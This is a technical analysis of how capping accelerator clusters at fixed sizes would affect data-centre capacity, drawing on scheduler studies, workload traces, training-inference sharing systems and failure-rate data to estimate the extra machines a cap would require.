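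Under MAST, Meta's global scheduler, one queue covers all the regions. Each region with the right data and hardware computes where it could place the next job and which running jobs it would have to stop, and MAST uses the best plan. Over a two-week period under MAST, jobs held 98% of the GPUs. Choudhury and colleagues give no figure from before MAST, and low-priority experiments would help to keep the GPUs allocated under the earlier system too.

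The 98% is still informative because MAST is itself a kind of routed partition. It can't split one job across clusters, and its largest region had 20,000 GPUs in around 20 clusters, or about 1,000 each. A region can therefore be almost fully allocated even when no job may cross a cluster boundary, at least if there is plenty of low-priority work and most jobs are small. At Meta, 99% of GPU workloads needed 128 GPUs or fewer. However, another program recomputed which machines belonged to each cluster, typically every 30 minutes, so Meta's arrangement was closer to a reconfigurable partition than to fixed pods.

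In a simulation in the same paper, Choudhury and colleagues replayed eight hours of jobs under MAST and under a simpler rule, which sent each job to the region with the least demand relative to its supply and left it there. Fewer than 1.3% of workloads missed their service targets at any time under MAST, but up to half of the high-priority workloads missed theirs in busy hours under the simpler rule, because it often sent them to regions where they could not displace low-priority work. Both methods kept every job within one region, so the difference came from the choice of region. Eight hours is a short test, but the result suggests that an operator with hundreds of capped clusters would need a scheduler with detailed information about all of them.

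Meta also had to move hundreds of petabytes of data between regions every day to make this sharing possible. A pod limited to 125 KB/s could receive about 11 GB a day. If that limit also covered storage, training jobs would have to run on clusters that already held their data or wait for a supervised loading period. Routing would then help training much less than it helps inference.

### When sharing makes waits longer

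A shared pool can also serve some customers worse than a private cluster would. Suppose a team owns four GPUs in one server and gives them to a shared pool in return for the right to use any four. When the team needs four GPUs together, the free ones may be in four different servers. The job then has to wait or run slowly, even though nobody has exceeded their share.

*HiveD* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2020) calls this a sharing anomaly and reports that real users were going back to private clusters because of it. Zhao and colleagues simulated two months of jobs from 11 groups of users on 2,232 GPUs. Under heavy load, some jobs waited over 8,000 minutes longer in the shared cluster than in private ones, though the paper's abstract gives a lower maximum of 1,000 minutes. The problem occurred with all three leading schedulers they tested.

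They then removed the two large groups that had waited longer in the shared cluster than they would have alone, along with those groups' GPUs, which made up 37% of the total. The other nine groups waited significantly longer in the smaller pool that remained. This comes close to testing how a sealed partition affects the remaining customers, although it measured delay rather than the number of extra machines needed.

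HiveD, the system Zhao and colleagues built, lets each group reserve blocks of GPUs that are close together, such as half a server or a whole one, instead of a number of GPUs. When a group asks for a block, HiveD gives it any free block of that size or, if there is none, splits a block of the next size up. When the group returns the block, HiveD merges it with the neighboring block if that is also free. Zhao and colleagues prove that HiveD can satisfy any series of requests that a private cluster could have satisfied. On a real cluster of 96 GPUs, jobs waited much less than in private clusters and finished about as quickly as when the schedulers managed the whole cluster freely.

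An operator under a cap could use HiveD's approach to promise a customer a block of 64 accelerators without isolating a cluster. HiveD also shows why any test of a cap needs a good scheduler for the uncapped fleet. A partition could appear to waste almost no extra capacity if it is compared with a badly run pool.

### Replaying the Alibaba trace

No one appears to have published a replay of a large accelerator workload under a range of caps. In related work, Li and colleagues used the 2026 Alibaba trace to count the large jobs that idle GPUs could host with and without a switch boundary, and Zhang and Liao used it to simulate different admission orders under a fixed placement rule. A replay would have to divide the fleet into capped clusters and find how many machines the workload then needs.

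The trace has most of the necessary inputs. According to Zhang and Liao, it contains a summary of job executions and three hourly tables, which cover the running pieces of jobs, the servers and the network equipment. The server table lists each machine's GPU model, number of GPUs, processor cores and access switch, so an analyst can rebuild the fleet from it. The last 75 days are the best to use because the execution records for that period are nearly complete. The replay should begin with the jobs already running on the first of those days, since starting with an empty fleet would make the early waits too short.

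For each cap, the analyst removes the jobs that the cap would stop and the work that the operator would lose. Jobs that can shrink keep their recorded size in the uncapped fleet and use fewer GPUs for longer in the capped one. The permitted work changes with $K$, so the analyst has to find $N_0$ again for each cap.

Both fleets should follow the same placement rule, and Alibaba's own is a natural choice. It considers the nodes that meet the job's requirements and picks the one with the fewest idle GPUs. Ties go to nodes that run jobs of the same priority. If a high-priority job finds no room, the scheduler stops the low-priority jobs that would lose the least work. For a job with $G$ GPUs that last saved its progress at time $\tau_{\text{ck}}$, the loss is

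$$C = G\,(\tau_{\text{now}} - \tau_{\text{ck}}).$$

Stopping an eight-GPU job half an hour after its last save wastes four GPU-hours.

In the uncapped fleet, a large job may span several switches, and Alibaba's rule tries to use as few as possible. It measures the spread by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the job's GPUs under switch $i$. A 128-GPU job has an entropy of 0.69 if two switches hold 64 GPUs each, and 0.23 if one holds 120 and the other 8, so the scheduler prefers the second arrangement. In the capped fleet, the rule needs one extra step at the start, which is to choose the fullest cluster with room for the whole job.

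The partition itself should follow the existing hardware. Since each access switch serves roughly 256 to 512 GPUs, caps of 256 and 512 come close to existing boundaries. Smaller caps would divide a switch's group, and larger ones would join several. These are the approximate numbers of clusters at each cap:

| Cap (GPUs) | Eight-GPU nodes per cluster | Clusters in the whole fleet | Clusters of H20s | Clusters of A100s |
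|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 2,430 | 410 | 68 |
| 128 | 16 | 1,210 | 205 | 34 |
| 256 | 32 | 610 | 103 | 17 |
| 512 | 64 | 300 | 51 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 150 | 26 | 4 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 76 | 13 | 2 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 38 | 6 | 1 |

The replay should test sealed, routed and reconfigurable versions of each partition. In the sealed version, each cluster could serve certain departments or, as in Google's test, a random share of the jobs. In the reconfigurable version, boundaries could change at set times, perhaps every 48 hours. If any version moves running jobs, the replay should account for the interruption, as Zhou and Wu do in their simulator, and should not move tasks that Alibaba has locked.

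To size each fleet, the analyst can adapt cell compaction. Zhou and Wu size their simulated clusters from the number of GPUs requested at the same time and the number of nodes the largest job needs, which is a reasonable starting point. The analyst then removes nodes at random from the uncapped fleet, and whole clusters from the capped one, until some class of jobs waits longer than its target. The classes should be narrow enough to separate a high-priority request for 64 GPUs from a request for one. The capped fleet should also be allowed one undersized cluster per GPU model. Otherwise, at a cap of 4,096, the smallest possible change in the number of H20s would be about 16%.

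Seven caps, three versions and 11 trials make 231 searches, and each search may need ten or more replays of 75 days. Google's experiments at one point used 200,000 processor cores, even though they packed only single snapshots. An analyst could start with snapshots of the busiest hours, which are enough to show packing losses, and save the full replays for a few caps.

The main output is $c(K)$ for each version and each GPU model. Comparing the sealed and routed versions would show how much capacity routing saves, and comparing the routed and reconfigurable versions would show how much more movable boundaries save. The replay should also measure how many GPU-hours each cap stops, shrinks or loses, and how long jobs of each size wait.

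### Errors that would bias the result

The missing job identifiers are probably the most serious problem. Treating every execution record as a separate job would split up large training runs and make the estimate too low, while merging all records that start together on the same GPU model would join some unrelated jobs and make it too high. Running the replay both ways would give a range for the estimate.

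Recorded running times are another source of error. Public traces omit the details needed to recalculate how long a job would take if placed elsewhere, so the simulator in *Accurate Simulation of Distributed Training Jobs with Network Contention Modeling* (2026) treats the recorded time as the time the job would take alone. MAST's simulator also reuses recorded times. At Alibaba, some jobs ran across several switches and lost bandwidth. They might finish sooner in a capped cluster under one switch, so keeping their recorded times would overstate the capacity lost to the cap. The scheduler in the replay must not use these times to plan ahead, because a real scheduler wouldn't have them in advance.

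For online services, the trace shows the GPUs each service reserved, but not individual user requests. Li and colleagues explain that departments reserve extra GPUs for daily peaks, breakdowns and special events. Those extra GPUs would appear in both fleets however the analyst divides the workload. The replay would therefore miss much of the loss for a company that serves many customers from one pool and relies on their peaks falling at different times.

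Some reserved GPUs could also be counted twice. Alibaba lets low-priority jobs use a high-priority service's GPUs while that service is on standby. This happens on as many as 10,000 GPUs, or 6% of the fleet, around midnight. The hourly table of running pieces marks these periods, but the execution summary that Zhang and Liao used does not. The double counting may not change the size of the fleet much, since demand is lower at night.

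A cap would also change what people request. Under a cap of 128 GPUs, a team that used to request 160 would probably redesign the job to fit, and a replay of old requests can't show this. Low-priority jobs are especially flexible because many exist only to use cheap spare capacity. If the replay requires them all to start as promptly as before, the result may include machines that no operator would buy. If it lets them wait indefinitely, they will fill the gaps at no apparent cost. The analyst should report the result under both assumptions, along with the delay to low-priority work.

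Before trying any cap, the analyst should replay the jobs on Alibaba's actual fleet. If the simulated allocation ratio or waiting times differ greatly from the recorded ones, the reconstructed jobs or the placement rule is wrong, and the analyst should correct the error before comparing fleets.

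## Moving capacity between training and inference

At Alibaba, low-priority jobs also run on GPUs that live services leave idle at night. Other operators do something similar, and some lend the idle machines to training. Most of this sharing could continue under a cap, because most of the work that fills the quiet hours fits inside one capped cluster. But switching a cluster to a model it does not already store could take days.

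### The daily cycle

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used to run separate clusters for training and inference. *Lyra* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports GPU use in one inference cluster of about 4,000 GPUs during a week in October 2020. The cluster had GPUs to spare except during a nightly peak of about four hours, when 95% of them were serving requests. That share fell to 42% before dawn and averaged about 65%.

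If online inference needs $P$ GPUs at the peak and $\bar{D}$ on average, a fleet just large enough for the peak has an average idle share of

$$1 - \frac{\bar{D}}{P}.$$

For ByteDance that is 1 − 65/95, or 32%.

Work that can wait for a quiet hour can use this capacity. Call the average number of GPUs it needs $B$. If it can run at any hour and on any idle GPU, one shared fleet needs only the larger of $P$ and $\bar{D} + B$, while two separate fleets need $P + B$. Separating them therefore increases the number of GPUs by

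$$\frac{P + B}{\max(P,\; \bar{D} + B)} - 1.$$

If a service needs 950 GPUs at its peak and 650 on average, and batch work needs another 250, a shared fleet of 950 can do both. Separate fleets need 1,200, which is 26% more. This percentage is highest when the batch work needs 300 GPUs, exactly filling the service's idle hours. It then reaches 32%, the same as the average share of the service's GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. Beyond that point the percentage falls, because additional batch work would require more machines even in a shared fleet.

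The formula assumes that batch work is always available, which isn't quite true at Alibaba. Li and colleagues, who published the Alibaba trace, found that training jobs also request far fewer GPUs late at night than during the day. GPUs running offline inference are much less busy at weekends. An operator can even out the load by letting jobs queue during the day, but only if their owners are willing to wait.

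### Lending servers at ByteDance

ByteDance's training jobs waited more than 50 minutes on average to start while its inference GPUs sat idle. Its researchers designed Lyra to lend the idle servers to training. The inference scheduler decides how many servers to lend and when to take them back, so live services have priority. Lyra then chooses which servers to return, aiming to interrupt as few training jobs as possible. Some jobs can run on a varying number of GPUs. Lyra puts the optional part of those jobs on borrowed servers, so it can often return a server by shrinking a job instead of stopping it.

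*Aryl* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, reports the results of lending alone. The researchers simulated 15 days of work on 3,544 training GPUs and 4,160 inference GPUs. Lending raised the share of GPUs in use across the two clusters from 52% to 66% and cut the average wait for training jobs from 51 minutes to 37. Usage of the borrowed servers stayed above 93%. There were about 12 interruptions for every 100 jobs submitted. In a test on 64 real GPUs, saving an interrupted job's progress and restarting it on other servers took an average of 63 seconds.

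The comparison was fair in that the same jobs ran with and without lending, but the two clusters had different chips. ByteDance trained mainly on Nvidia V100s and ran inference mainly on weaker T4s. In the hardware test, three borrowed servers did about as much training as one of the training cluster's own. The rise from 52% to 66% counts occupied GPUs, so it overstates the gain in useful work. At most 21% of the training jobs could run on any type of GPU, which limited how many could move to borrowed servers.

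Lyra lends one server at a time. Capping clusters at 128 accelerators would not hinder a job that fits in one cluster, but a larger job could no longer combine borrowed servers from several clusters.

### SpotGPU, step by step

Alibaba runs training and inference in one fleet, but it still had to persuade departments to give up the GPUs they were holding in reserve. Departments are reluctant to release any unless they can get them back quickly. Alibaba's system for this is called SpotGPU, and Li and colleagues describe how it works:

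1. A department marks part of a high-priority service as on standby for a chosen period, in return for a rebate.
2. SpotGPU stops sending requests to that part of the service and replaces its main program with a command that does nothing. This releases the GPUs but leaves the service's software on the server, so a restart can skip the download.
3. A low-priority job starts on the free GPUs at a discounted price. The scheduler never interrupts another job to make room for it.
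4. When the service needs its GPUs again, the server tells the low-priority job to stop. The job then has up to 60 seconds to run whatever shutdown steps its owner has written, such as saving its progress.
5. The job exits, or the system kills it when the time runs out, and SpotGPU restarts the service's original program.

Stopping the low-priority job took 13 seconds on average, and 95% of jobs had stopped within 48 seconds. SpotGPU had to kill fewer than 5% of them. The service needs somewhat longer to start answering requests again, because its program has to restart and presumably reload the model into GPU memory, so a department would be wise to end its standby period a few minutes before the morning rush.

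To limit disruption from evictions, the scheduler also places new low-priority jobs on the servers with the fewest past evictions and new high-priority jobs on those with the most. This keeps evictions on the same servers so that jobs on other servers can run undisturbed. Li and colleagues compared the scheduler with a version that ignored eviction history, mixed the two priorities on the same servers, and chose at random which jobs to stop. Low-priority jobs took 24% less time to finish under the full scheduler, with no effect on high-priority jobs.

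On average, low-priority jobs used 90% of the standby capacity, which peaks at as many as 10,000 GPUs around midnight.

The low-priority job takes over the GPUs that the service has stopped using, so none of these steps moves anything between clusters. For jobs that fit on one server, the method would work even under a cap of 8 GPUs.

### What 68% and 93% mean

High-priority jobs hold 68% of Alibaba's GPUs, and low-priority jobs bring the total to 93%. SpotGPU probably accounts for less than the full 25-percentage-point difference, which Li and colleagues present as its benefit. The 68% is what remains after subtracting the low-priority jobs from the same fleet, and Alibaba did not run a comparable fleet without SpotGPU. In such a fleet, some departments would probably have paid full price for work they now run at a discount, which would have raised the 68%. Others might have run cheap jobs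 on unreserved GPUs under a simpler scheduler.

Standby GPUs can account for only part of the low-priority work. A quarter of the fleet is about 39,000 GPUs, but low-priority jobs occupy roughly 9,000 standby GPUs even at midnight. Most low-priority work must be running on GPUs that no high-priority job has reserved.

The two percentages give a rough estimate of how many GPUs sharing saves. If Alibaba could assign only 68% of its GPUs, it would need 37% more (93/68 = 1.37), or about 57,000 extra, to hold the same jobs. That estimate is high because a separate fleet for low-priority work would not need to keep a third of its GPUs free. If that separate fleet ran 93% full, Alibaba would need about 42,000 extra GPUs, or 27% more.

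The amount differs greatly between chips. On the older A10s, high-priority jobs alone occupy 87% of the GPUs, and high- and low-priority jobs together occupy 97%, so the same ratio gives 11% more machines. On H800s the shares are 55% and 87%, which gives 58% more machines. Keeping low-priority jobs out would therefore waste the most capacity on some of the most powerful chips.

A cap would cause losses of this size only if it came with a rule keeping low-priority jobs out of the clusters that serve live traffic. A sealed partition might keep them out if they belong to other departments or customers. Under a routed partition, any job that fits inside a cluster can still use its idle capacity.

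At Alibaba, nearly all low-priority work would fit under a cap of 128 GPUs. About 99% of offline inference is low-priority, compared with 6% of training. Applying those shares to the mix of GPU-hours described earlier, offline inference makes up about 94% of low-priority work and training about 5%. If Alibaba's low-priority training jobs had the same range of sizes as the jobs on Meta's research clusters, those using 256 GPUs or more would account for only about 3% of all low-priority work. The rest could still run under the cap, except for the few training jobs between 128 and 256 GPUs.

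### Fleets built for any purpose

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs inference on all its nodes during the daytime peak and moves some of them to research and training at night, according to its 2025 account of its online service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. All of its inference for the V3 and R1 models ran on H800s, which are powerful enough for training, so DeepSeek avoided the mismatch between chips that limited Lyra.

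Under a cap, DeepSeek could still switch nodes from inference to training each night, but they would have to work as separate small clusters. A hundred spare nodes could run a hundred experiments or several fine-tuning jobs, but not one large training run.

Western cloud companies also want equipment that can change uses. On an earnings call in October 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a "fungible fleet" for every stage of AI work, from pretraining to inference (Microsoft, 2025). He also listed recommendation engines, databases and streaming among its uses. His remarks show that the company plans its purchases around this flexibility, but not how much capacity moves between uses each day.

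Being able to move capacity between training and inference also protects a cloud provider against losing a large customer. An analyst on the call asked whether a few AI companies had promised to buy more computing than they could pay for. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, answered that the company buys chips only when contracts begin and that its fleet can serve any customer "for any purpose". If a large customer left, Microsoft could give the machines to someone else. A cap would weaken this protection because the replacement could not be a company that wanted to train a frontier model. This would matter less while inference customers were waiting for capacity, and Microsoft expected demand to exceed supply until at least the middle of 2026.

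SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, takes a similar approach. In its filing to go public, quoted by Willison (2026), it says it can use its computing for its own AI or rent it out. It was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II data center while renting capacity there and at the original Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice, and SpaceX could then use the returned chips for its own training. Under a cap, it would have to find enough inference or other small jobs to fill them.

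These examples raise an accounting problem. Suppose large training runs used to occupy an operator's spare GPUs every night, and a cap stops them. The permitted work needs no more machines than before, so $c(K)$ does not change. But the operator must still own enough GPUs for the daytime peak, and its inference customers must now pay for all of them.

This example uses the 950-GPU service above and made-up prices. At $2 per GPU-hour, the fleet costs $45,600 a day. Inference leaves an average of 300 GPUs idle. If large training jobs paid $1 per GPU-hour to use them before the cap, they brought in $7,200 a day, and inference had to cover the other $38,400. After the cap, inference has to cover the full $45,600, which is 19% more, unless other work fills the idle hours. The operator loses this income because the training runs stop, so the loss belongs in the separate record of what the cap prevents.

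### Which work still fits

What can replace those runs depends on how much data a job has to send across the boundary:

| Use of idle capacity | Fits inside a capped cluster? | What has to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Batch inference | Yes | Inputs and outputs |
| Evaluation | Yes | Test questions and answers, plus the model itself if it is new |
| Data generation | Yes | Prompts and generated text |
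| Small fine-tuning | Yes, unless the rules allow only inference | Training data and the finished model |
| Reinforcement learning | Depends on the size of the training part | Prompts, generated text and updated parameters |
| Large training | No | Gradients, usually at every step |

Evaluation means running a model on test questions to measure its abilities, and data generation means using a model to write text for training another model. In both, each copy of the model can run independently, so an operator can spread a large batch over as many clusters as it likes.

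Batch inference can run into a limit on outside bandwidth, though, because it keeps GPUs much busier than a typical live service does. At the 10,000 tokens a second per GPU that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed, a cluster of 128 would send or receive about 2.6 MB/s. A limit of 1 MB/s would hold it to 39% of that speed, and a limit of 125 KB/s to 5%. Many models run far more slowly, and text compresses well, so the usual slowdown would be smaller. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let an operator negotiate a higher limit after showing that its inference needs one. An operator that plans to run batch work at night should base its request on that work rather than on its daytime chat traffic.

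A fine-tuning job close to the size of the cap needs a whole cluster, so the router has to pack the night's requests onto as few clusters as possible. At ByteDance's ratio of 42 to 95, a service that fills 100 clusters at its peak needs about 44 before dawn, leaving 56 that can each run one large fine-tuning job.

Many of these jobs would not finish in one night. The large jobs that Lyra could stretch or shrink ran for 14.2 hours on average. An operator can save such a job on the cluster's own disks in the morning and resume it there the next night, without a large transfer. But the job then has to wait for that cluster, even if another becomes free first.

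### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at practice tasks counts as inference, and a small run can do both this and the training inside one cluster. If four GPUs generate attempts for every one that trains, a cluster of 128 GPUs would have about 102 generating and 26 training.

A bigger run could keep the training part in one cluster and spread the generation of attempts over many others. The attempts are mostly text, so sending them back takes little bandwidth. Generation is also well suited to running at low priority, because if a live service needs its GPUs back, the run loses only a few unfinished attempts. The difficulty is sending the updated parameters out to the generating clusters.

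Sending a single update of all the parameters of a very large model would take days at the proposed limits. One way to avoid this is LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the additional set were a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-R1, it would be about 1.3 GB and would take 22 minutes to send at 1 MB/s, or three hours at 125 KB/s. Whether that is fast enough depends on how well the learning method works with attempts generated by a slightly old model.

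Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and LoRA among the methods that a bandwidth limit may fail to stop, and leave the full analysis to later work. A cap of 128 would still rule out campaigns as large as Beam's, but not runs that do a little training and a lot of generation. A regulator may not want to permit such runs even if the network can carry them. An analyst should therefore estimate $c(K)$ both with and without them in the permitted workload.

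### Loading a different model

Filling a quiet cluster with other work often means changing the model it runs. A model with $p$ parameters, stored at $b$ bytes each, takes

$$t = \frac{bp}{r}$$

seconds to enter a cluster whose outside link carries $r$ bytes a second. At 1 MB/s, loading the 1.34 TB of DeepSeek-R1 takes 1.34 million seconds, or about 15.5 days.

| Parameters | Size at two bytes each | At 125 KB/s | At 1 MB/s | At 125 MB/s |
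|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 36 hours | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 5.6 days | 17 hours | 8 minutes |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 75 days | 9.4 days | 1.8 hours |
| 671 billion | 1.34 TB | 124 days | 15.5 days | 3 hours |

Storing each parameter in one byte would halve these times, but nearly eight days is still far too long for a nightly change. Even a soft limit can slow loading. The prototype by Sarbakysh and Moskvin also raises an alert when more than 2 GB crosses between nodes in an hour, and an operator that stayed just under that threshold would need 28 days to load the same model.

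The simplest answer is to store model copies inside the cluster, as with the rarely used models at Alibaba. With 10 TB of disk space per server, a 16-server cluster could hold more than 100 models the size of DeepSeek-R1 and switch between them every night. The disks would add some cost, but the operator would not need more accelerators.

Stored copies don't help with a new model. This mostly affects evaluation and fine-tuning, which otherwise fit well into idle hours. A company developing a model evaluates many successive versions of it, each with different parameters. Even for an 8-billion-parameter model, sending one version at 1 MB/s would take 4.4 hours of the night. The operator could avoid the transfer by evaluating a small model in the cluster that trained it. For a fine-tuned model, it could send only the LoRA parameters to clusters that already store the original.

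Larger changes need an exception to the limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing infrequent bursts, or judging traffic by its total over a longer period. They also propose a server that the regulator trusts. The operator would copy the new model to that server, the regulator would confirm that the model may enter the cluster, and the server would send it in at high speed. With a single 400 Gb/s link, the server could deliver DeepSeek-R1 to one cluster in 27 seconds and to a hundred clusters, one after another, in about 45 minutes.

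They point out that loading a model, unlike training, moves data in only one direction. A regulator could therefore allow fast transfers from the trusted server into a cluster while keeping all outgoing transfers slow. That would be safer than returning the whole network to normal speed, but inspectors would have to check that the fast link could not carry data out.

The timing of exceptions also matters. A fleet that moves between training and inference every evening and morning switches twice a day, but the pods Scher and Thiergart proposed might return to normal speed only every 48 hours. An operator could bring in new models during those periods and rely on stored copies in between. If none of a cluster's stored models were in demand and the need for a new one arose at a random time, the cluster would wait an average of 24 hours for the next period. For 128 accelerators, that is about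 3,100 idle GPU-hours.

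## Keeping spare machines for failures and maintenance

A cluster can also lose hours of work when one node breaks. Training jobs are especially vulnerable because the other nodes wait for gradients that never arrive. The job stops, the operator replaces the broken node, and all the nodes restart from the last saved copy of the model. If no replacement is free, the healthy nodes stay idle until someone repairs the broken one.

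Operators therefore keep spares. Each training run on the Aurora supercomputer starts with extra buffer nodes, according to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026). If a node crashes, or starts producing invalid numbers that could corrupt the model, the software replaces it with a buffer node and restarts the run. In a single pool, many jobs can share the same spares because they rarely all need them at once. In a capped cluster with permanent boundaries, a job that spans several nodes can use only the spares inside its own cluster.

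### How many nodes an operator can promise

Suppose each node is down a fraction $p$ of the time, independently of the others. The probability that exactly $j$ of $n$ nodes are down is

$$P(j) = \binom{n}{j}\,p^j(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

If $p$ is 2%, all the nodes in a 16-node cluster work $0.98^{16}$, or 72%, of the time, so at least one is down 28% of the time. More than one is down 4% of the time, and more than two only 0.4%. An operator that wants to keep its promise to a customer 99% of the time therefore needs two spares and can promise 14 nodes, or 87.5% of the cluster.

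In a pool of 1,250 nodes, 25 are down on average, and more than 37 are down less than 1% of the time. The operator can therefore promise 1,213 nodes, or 97% of the pool. Promising the same number from sealed 16-node clusters would take 87 clusters, or 1,392 nodes in total, 11% more than the single pool needs.

This table gives the number of nodes that an operator can promise 99% of the time for different caps and failure rates:

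| Cap (accelerators) | Nodes | Each down 0.5% of the time | Down 2% | Down 3.83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 7 (88%) | 6 (75%) | 6 (75%) |
| 128 | 16 | 15 (94%) | 14 (88%) | 13 (81%) |
| 256 | 32 | 30 (94%) | 29 (91%) | 28 (88%) |
| 512 | 64 | 62 (97%) | 60 (94%) | 57 (89%) |
| 1,024 | 128 | 125 (98%) | 121 (95%) | 117 (91%) |
| No cap | 1,250 | 1,237 (99%) | 1,213 (97%) | 1,186 (95%) |

At a cap of 128, sealed clusters need about 6% more nodes than the pool if nodes are down 0.5% of the time, and 17% more if they are down 3.83% of the time. At a cap of 1,024, with nodes down 2% of the time, the difference is under 3%. The differences change slightly unevenly because an operator must keep a whole number of spares. With eight nodes and the same 2% downtime, an operator with a single spare would keep the promise 98.97% of the time, which most customers would probably accept.

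### Work that can continue on fewer nodes

Much of the permitted work doesn't need a fixed number of nodes. If each copy of a model runs on one node, a failure removes one copy, and the router sends its requests to the others. The number of working nodes across the fleet is the same with or without boundaries, so a routed partition needs no extra spares for this work. Some training jobs, like those that ByteDance's Lyra ran on borrowed servers, can also shrink, so they would continue on the remaining 15 nodes after a failure.

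Model copies that span several nodes fall in between. A 16-node cluster can hold four copies of a model that needs four nodes per copy. When one node fails, only three copies fit, and three healthy nodes sit idle. At a failure rate of 2%, such clusters keep 93% of their nodes in use on average, compared with 98% in a large pool, so the capped fleet needs about 5% more nodes. Running small jobs on the idle nodes could reduce that loss.

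Jobs that need a whole cluster are affected most. With 78 clusters of 16 nodes each, an operator can count on having only about 47 fully intact clusters 99% of the time. A single pool of the same size could run 75 such jobs, because it can assemble any 16 working nodes. Routing doesn't help these jobs, but a reconfigurable partition would if it let the operator swap individual nodes between clusters.

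### Measured failure rates

Kokolis and colleagues recorded 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days on one of Meta's research clusters and 2.34 on the other. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster reliability, cites 466 failures in 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training, 78% of them in hardware. That run used 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 nodes, so its rate was about 4.2 failures per 1,000 node-days, between the rates of the two research clusters.

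To find how often a node is down, an analyst also needs the repair time. If a node fails $f$ times per day in service and takes $r$ days to repair, it is down a share

$$p = \frac{fr}{1+fr}$$

of the time. At 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days, three-day repairs give 1.9%, close to the 2% in the example. At 2.34 failures and one-day repairs, the share is only 0.2%.

Shou and colleagues measured the share of nodes that were down on a training cluster of 360 eight-GPU nodes over 160 days. The average was 3.83%, and the 99th percentile was 7.22%, or 26 nodes, compared with the 23 predicted by the binomial formula. Failures were therefore somewhat more bunched than the formula assumes, and an operator that relied on it would keep slightly too few spares.

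Nodes can also be unavailable without being broken. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, describes how operators withhold suspect nodes from multi-node jobs. In a 16-node cluster, withholding one node removes 6% of the capacity.

A cap could raise these rates if it slowed repairs, for example by making operators wait for an inspector before replacing a broken chip. At Meta's higher failure rate, two-week repairs would leave 8.3% of nodes down, and an operator could promise only 12 nodes from each 16-node cluster. The sealed fleet would need about 29% more nodes than a pool with three-day repairs. Approving repairs quickly could therefore save an operator more than doubling the cap to 256 would.

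### How ByteDance chooses its spares

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which sizes its spare pool with the same binomial formula. It estimates each machine's daily failure rate from past records and keeps enough spares to cover the 99th percentile of simultaneous failures. Each spare runs a self-check, installs the job's software, and stays in a low-power mode until needed. When ByteRobust uses a spare, it prepares another in the background.

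For machines with 16 GPUs each, the policy gives these numbers:

| Machines in the job | Spares | Spares as a share of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 512 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.4% |

One job on 1,024 machines needs four spares, but the same number of machines split into eight separate groups of 128 needs 16. These numbers fit a failure rate of about 0.12% per machine per day. At that rate, a 16-machine cluster has a 1.9% chance of a failure on a given day, so each cluster needs its own spare. Splitting 1,024 machines into 64 such clusters therefore requires 64 spares, or 6% of the fleet.

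These shares are much lower than in the 2% example because ByteDance's spares only have to last until the system prepares new ones. The shares also exclude machines under repair, whose replacements come from the rest of the fleet. A sealed cluster can't draw on a wider fleet, so the earlier calculation is the better guide for it.

Some of ByteRobust's methods also depend on having a large fleet. When the system can't identify which machine caused a job to hang, it removes the whole group of suspect machines. In a 9,600-GPU job, this group is typically eight machines, of which only one or two are faulty. Removing eight machines takes out less than 1% of that job's 1,200 machines, but half of a 16-node cluster.

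### Google's fixed and movable boundaries

Google's TPU v4 system provides the best evidence on how much movable boundaries help when machines fail. It has 4,096 chips in 64 racks, which Google calls cubes, each with 16 four-chip servers. The optical switches described earlier can join any set of cubes.

*Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu et al., 2023) calculated the share of a system that an operator could use for 1,024-chip jobs if each server worked 99.9% of the time and the promised capacity had to be available 97% of the time. The share was 25% with fixed links and 75% with optical switches.

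Simple arithmetic reproduces both figures. Fixed links would divide the system into four groups of 256 servers, and all the servers in a group work at once only $0.999^{256}$, or 77%, of the time. At least two groups are intact 96.2% of the time, just short of the target, so the operator can promise only one group. With optical switches, any 16 working cubes can form a group. A cube works 98.4% of the time, so about one in 64 is down on average. Three groups need 48 working cubes, which are practically always available, but a fourth group would need all 64 to be working.

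The gap is wide partly because every job in the calculation has the same large size. For jobs of 64 chips, which fit in one cube, Liu and colleagues found no difference between fixed and movable links. *TPU v4* reports that 43% of the groups of chips requested on a sample day in November 2022 were that small. It also puts the cost of the optical equipment at under 5% of the system's total, which is cheap if large jobs are common.

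*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from working systems. On the older TPU v3, which had fixed links, availability dropped steeply as jobs approached 1,024 chips. On TPU v4, it stayed at about 94% for jobs of up to roughly 3,200 chips. The difference is in the same direction as in the calculation, though the links may not explain all of it because the two systems also use different chips.

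How this lesson applies to a capped fleet depends on which parts the operator can swap. Google replaces a whole cube when one server fails. An operator with capped clusters of 128 accelerators would need to swap single nodes, because swapping a whole cluster achieves no more than routing the work to another cluster, which the operator can already do.

Movable boundaries also add equipment that can fail. The system has 48 optical switches, and if each works 99.9% of the time, all 48 work at once only 95% of the time. Any failure slows every job that spans several cubes. Google's software now routes traffic around a failed switch, and in tests on three configurations, the network kept at least 92% of its normal speed.

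### Planned maintenance

Operators also take working machines out of service to update software or replace parts. Zu and colleagues report that Google's maintenance system warns the scheduler, which notifies running jobs so they can save their progress and move. Google's report on its Gemini models, reproduced by HackerNoon, says the company held back a few cubes in each 4,096-chip system for failures and rolling maintenance.

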